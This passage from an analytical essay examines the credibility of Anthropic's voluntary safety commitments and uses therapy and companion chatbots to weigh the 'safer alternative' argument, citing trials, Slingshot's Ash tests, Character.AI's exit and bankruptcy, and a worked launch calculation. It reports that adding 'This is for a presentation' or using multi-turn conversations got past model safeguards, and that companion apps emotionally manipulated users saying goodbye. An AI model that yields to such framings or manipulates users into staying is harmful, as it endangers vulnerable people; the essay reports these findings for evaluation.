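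However, staying puts little pressure on the company unless it believes that people will leave if it crosses some line. Karnofsky says he has written down when he would favour a pause by Anthropic alone, but as long as the list is private, neither the public nor his colleagues can hold him to it. Many employees also own shares in the company they would have to oppose. Axios reported that by late November many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back, though its staff will find out whether it does before anyone else.

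### Promises that would hold when they became expensive

Outsiders can easily check whether a company publishes what it promised, such as a Risk Report within six months, a note of where the company removed something from it, and an account of how each version of the policy differs from the last. Anthropic also pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a model's safeguards are good enough, whether a delay was real, or whether the company has the clear lead that would oblige it to wait. METR can investigate such questions from inside the company, for as long as Anthropic lets it.

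A company may still break a promise that people can check once keeping it hurts the business. A company that cares only about its interests keeps a promise when breaking it would do the company more harm. Leaders with a conscience will accept larger losses to keep their word, but competition increases those losses, and people who are bearing them can usually find a reason why the promise no longer makes sense. A company that breaks a voluntary policy mainly damages its reputation. Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety commitment in February 2026 and completed the largest share offering in history that November, so the damage was bearable.

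The first two commitments in Appendix A would probably hold, because Anthropic has promised to wait mainly where it has little to lose by waiting. If it has a clear lead, it can lose no more than that lead. If its competitors are all careful, they are accepting similar losses. A promise would be worth most in the remaining case, where careless rivals are close and every week of delay may lose customers and staff. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing that anyone could build AI safely. He has not said what evidence would change his mind, and the people who would have to recognise that evidence have more to lose from it than almost anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which is a fair summary of the record so far.

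Law can make breaking a promise more expensive, but so far only slightly. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. That is a trivial sum for a company that has just raised $81 billion. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

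A company could make its promise to stay careful more believable by giving up some of its freedom to change its own safety rules. It could promise six months' notice before weakening any safeguard, so that it could not rewrite a rule as soon as the rule became inconvenient. It could also let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and agree by contract not to release the model until that body is satisfied. Amodei has asked Congress for something stronger, a law that would let the government block dangerous models from every company, including his own. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race when it should, and that wish is reasonable until such a law passes.

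## Therapy and companion chatbots as a test case

The safer-alternative argument is easier to check for a therapy chatbot than for a frontier model, because the harm falls on particular users and outsiders can test the replies. Makers of therapy chatbots argue that people already confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT and would be safer with a chatbot built for the purpose. Slingshot AI's slides for the FDA give the example of a user who has just lost a job and a partner and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. An unnamed assistant gives the height of the Willis Tower, while Slingshot's chatbot, Ash, first checks that the user is safe.

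In *Beyond Simulations*, a paper on Ash, Slingshot researchers Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which nearly half of people with mental health conditions said they turned to language models for help. They add that general models still fail fairly basic safety tests.

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, raise the same question. They also provide most of the evidence about what users do when a supplier leaves the market.

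### People already confide in general chatbots

About 3 in 10 Americans aged 18 to 29 asked a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year, according to a poll that KFF Health News cites. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI tools this way. Nearly 60% of all adults who did so never followed up with a professional. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

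The figures for teenagers are higher but harder to interpret. Deccan Herald cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions. Robb's *AI Companions Presentation* gives the organisation's definition, which excludes homework helpers but includes role-play with characters from games and books. The share of teenagers who look to chatbots for emotional support must therefore be smaller.

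The demand clearly exists, but the people behind it may never look for a therapy app. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that people often start these conversations with a chatbot they already use for writing or everyday questions, without first choosing a mental health tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with an email to her boss and ends up describing a panic attack has not compared products, so a careful company can't easily win her over with a better one. The people who do search for a therapy app may include many who have never confided in a chatbot.

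### Testing whether the purpose-built chatbot is safer

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot does not test this premise. In 2025, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, freely for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

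After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, but The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, reports that all three groups also improved more than the people on the waiting list.

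The comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial measures how Therabot affects people who would otherwise not use one. Nearly three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment, and the trial doesn't show whether they would have been worse off with ChatGPT. The researchers also reviewed the conversations and stood ready to step in if a participant was suicidal or Therabot replied badly. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health. A company that cites these results to support an unsupervised launch is relying on evidence from a supervised product.

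Kuta and colleagues (2026) made the more relevant comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a randomised feasibility trial. People who used the therapy chatbot did somewhat better on depression and anxiety than those who used the general chatbot, but the differences were not statistically significant. A larger or longer trial might find a real benefit. The trial compared symptoms, but a product could treat depression no better than ChatGPT and still be much safer for the few users in crisis.

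Slingshot's own tests support the premise better. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, gave Ash and six general models the same 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. They repeated each prompt 100 times and had a language model judge the replies. Ash gave a potentially harmful reply 6.2% of the time, and the general models did so between 18% and 52% of the time. If harm to users is proportional to the rate of such replies, *h*(safer) / *h*(worse) is between 0.12 and 0.34.

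That ratio varies a lot with the wording of the prompt. On plain prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 8.2% of the time. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation", the rates rose to 10% and 10.5%, nearly eliminating Ash's advantage. DeepSeek's model did better than Ash on plain prompts about drugs. On two other sets of tests, one of which used multi-turn conversations to get around safeguards, every model gave harmful replies close to 100% of the time.

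The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to finished products. ChatGPT may therefore be safer than the OpenAI models in the test, and the Ash app safer than its underlying model. OpenAI has since released newer models. Ash's caution also has a drawback. When asked factual questions about suicide that clinicians considered very low-risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, it answered directly about 5% of the time, while OpenAI's models always did. A user who can't get an answer from Ash may ask ChatGPT instead.

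Stamatis and colleagues then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. They found three in which a user mentioned self-injury and neither the model nor the app's separate warning system offered crisis resources. Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and Ash had offered help in all six. These results are reassuring, but the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, and the study had no comparable sample of ChatGPT conversations.

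Another study of Ash left out the people most in need of a safer chatbot. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults for up to a year, excluding people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Depression and anxiety fell on average, although 57% of participants showed little response and the study had no control group. Slingshot tells users that Ash isn't for emergencies, but an app open to the public will still attract some people in crisis.

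Common Sense Media has no product to sell, and its assessments support the premise only in part. It rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI "Unacceptable" for teenagers' mental health support. But its *AI Mental Health Apps* found that even the safer apps built for that purpose had gaps.

### Where users went when suppliers left

Woebot was a therapy chatbot that guided people through cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that it closed on 30 June 2025 and that its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Users had until that date to download their conversations, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

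Competitors soon tried to recruit Woebot's users. In *Woebot Shut Down?*, Drut (2026), who runs a competing company, recommends alternatives to them. He says 1.5 million users lost Woebot with "no warning", although Woebot's maker had emailed them in April. The shutdown was a natural experiment, but there seem to be no published figures on how many of these users moved to another therapy app, turned to ChatGPT or stopped using chatbots.

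Character.AI's exit from the teenage market provides more evidence. The company lets people talk to characters that other users create. After families sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat from 25 November 2025. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that they could still make videos and stories with the characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) put under-18s at about 10% of the company's 20 million users, or roughly two million people.

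Small developers immediately tried to attract these users. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives and developers replying with links to their own apps. Noé Campo built one such app, Seewa AI, in three weeks. He could read every conversation on it, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let people use models without safeguards, and he said it reached 100,000 users. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represented a bereaved mother against Character.AI, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

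So the replacements appeared quickly and some were worse, as the safer-alternative argument predicts. But even if every OpenCharacter user had been a teenager barred from Character.AI, they would make up only 5% of those barred. Larger apps may have taken more. AppGoblin's download estimates for Chai, a competing app, show installs rising from 10.7 million to 19.2 million in the year to February 2026, but most of that year came before the ban, and AppGoblin describes the trend as steady.

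Other teenagers never left Character.AI, which *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes is easy to join with a false age. Some of those who lost access missed it for good reasons. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users who favoured stronger protection for minors still described a sudden, total restriction as harmful, because it also took away emotional support and creative play. For them, having no chatbot was harmful, whereas the break-even condition treats it as a harmless baseline.

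### What happened to Character.AI's promises

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But it might have failed even if it had never harmed anyone. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs.

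On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) explains that accounts and chat histories will transfer to the buyer so people can keep using the service, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

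The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. But people who confided in one company must now trust another that they did not choose. The buyer's promise is weak evidence, like that provided by frontier safety policies, and a new owner has a financial reason to loosen the standards. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 exchanges in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. The Bureau reports that 37% of the apps' replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there, and that such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A therapy chatbot that suggests sleep at three in the morning loses that extra use, so its owners will be tempted to change it when money runs short.

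### How regulators responded

A careful product could make AI therapy look respectable, but American regulators have been slow to accept it. On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members expected the chatbot to give people earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. For a version that worked without a clinician, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. They also doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was the ideal comparison group.

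Slingshot asked the committee for lighter regulation. In its slides, it recommended applying the FDA's existing guidance for general wellness products, which the agency mostly leaves alone if their risk is low. It also recommended clear labels and listed good design principles, such as discouraging endless conversations. But any careless company can call its chatbot a wellness product too, so Slingshot's proposal would give its worst competitors the same easy way into the market without requiring them to match Ash's safeguards.

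State legislators, by contrast, have restricted AI therapy. Illinois and Nevada have banned the use of AI to treat mental health, while Utah requires therapy chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to protect users' health information. Fortune (2025) reports that some apps have blocked users in states with bans, but that many of the new laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Illinois, Slingshot urged people who downloaded Ash to complain to their legislators that the law had banned apps like Ash while unregulated chatbots could still cause harm.

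The complaint is fair, because a law that applies only to products sold as therapy removes the companies that admit what their product is for and leaves their users with general assistants. Woebot's closure fits this pattern. But a state could also fix this by holding ChatGPT to the same standard when its users are in distress, which would protect far more people than exempting Ash.

### One launch decision

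Suppose a company has built a therapy chatbot much like Ash and expects a million users in its first year. It wants to know whether launching would reduce serious harm. Combining the earlier break-even conditions, it should launch if

*d* × *r* > *h*(safer) / *h*(worse) + *L*.

The worse product here is a general chatbot. As before, *d* is the share of the new product's users who would otherwise confide in the general chatbot, *r* is the fraction by which they cut back on doing so, and *L* is the number of other people who turn to the general chatbot because of the launch, per user of the new product.

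| Input | Value | Basis | The launch fails if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*(safer) / *h*(worse) | 0.30 | Measured in part: harmful replies from Ash and GPT-5 | above 0.37 |
| *d* | 60% | Assumed | below 50% |
| *r* | 70% | Assumed | below 58% |
| *L* | 0.05 | Assumed | above 0.12 |

With these values the left-hand side is 0.42 and the right-hand side is 0.35, so the company should launch. If general chatbots seriously harm 10 in every 100,000 people who confide in them, the new chatbot harms 30 of its users and leads to harm elsewhere for another 5 people, but it prevents 42 cases. The launch therefore means seven fewer people are seriously harmed each year.

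That result holds at every overall safety ratio in Slingshot's tests. Even at 0.34, the least favourable, the right-hand side is only 0.39. But a modest change in behaviour would reverse it. If users cut back on ChatGPT by 50% instead of 70%, the launch would prevent only 30 cases and harm five more people than it spared. A lower *d* could have the same effect. If the new chatbot's users were no more likely than other young adults to have already confided in a chatbot, *d* would be about 30%, and the launch would harm more people than it spared even if they all stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

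The company therefore most needs data on switching, which neither Therabot's researchers nor Slingshot's have measured. But the safety figure isn't settled either. If real harm matched the pattern of results for self-harm prompts with the presentation excuse, the ratio against Gemini would be about 0.95, and no amount of switching would be enough.

The sum also leaves out the chatbot's benefits. The Therabot trial suggests that newcomers could gain a lot under supervision, but a company that relied on the trial would have to show that its unsupervised product helps them as much.

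### Starting with a smaller launch

Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara AI, in 2025 because he had come to think it too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. He could have used the safer-alternative argument to keep it open, since Fortune (2025) reports that many of his potential users relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yara had run out of money in July, which contributed to the closure, but Braidwood said his doubts had made him reluctant to ask an interested fund for more.

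The company in the example also has an option between his decision and a full launch. It could admit 20,000 people who say they already confide in a general chatbot, and have clinicians review worrying conversations. Suppose 90% of these people are telling the truth, supervision halves the harm ratio to 0.15, and *L* falls to 0.01 because the company doesn't advertise. The limited launch then reduces harm as long as users cut back on general chatbots by more than about 18%. It therefore reduces harm whether *r* is 50% or 70%, while the full launch did so at only one of those values.

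A launch this small prevents less than one case a year, and its main value is what the company learns. If the company admits applicants at random and tracks how both accepted and rejected applicants use ChatGPT, it can measure *r* within months. It will not learn much about rare harms, because 20,000 users are too few.

Suppose the company thinks *r* is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. A full launch now would spare seven people a year if *r* is 70% and harm five if it is 50%, so on average it would spare one. If the company runs the small launch for six months and opens to everyone only if *r* turns out to be 70%, it would spare on average about two people in the first year and three or four in each later year. Waiting is better, even though it delays the benefit to people who would have switched immediately.

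In theory, a company could do about as well by launching fully and withdrawing after six months if the results were poor. But to measure *r*, it would still need a randomly chosen group without access. Withdrawal could also harm users who had come to depend on the chatbot, as some of Character.AI's teenagers had, and people who started confiding in ChatGPT because of the launch would not necessarily stop.

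The small launch cannot show that the full one will be as safe, because clinicians can review the worrying conversations of 20,000 people far more easily than those of a million. If the company drops that supervision when it expands, the harm ratio in the example rises from 0.15 back to 0.30. The company should therefore test the version it intends to sell before opening it to everyone, with clinicians watching but stepping in only when someone is in danger.
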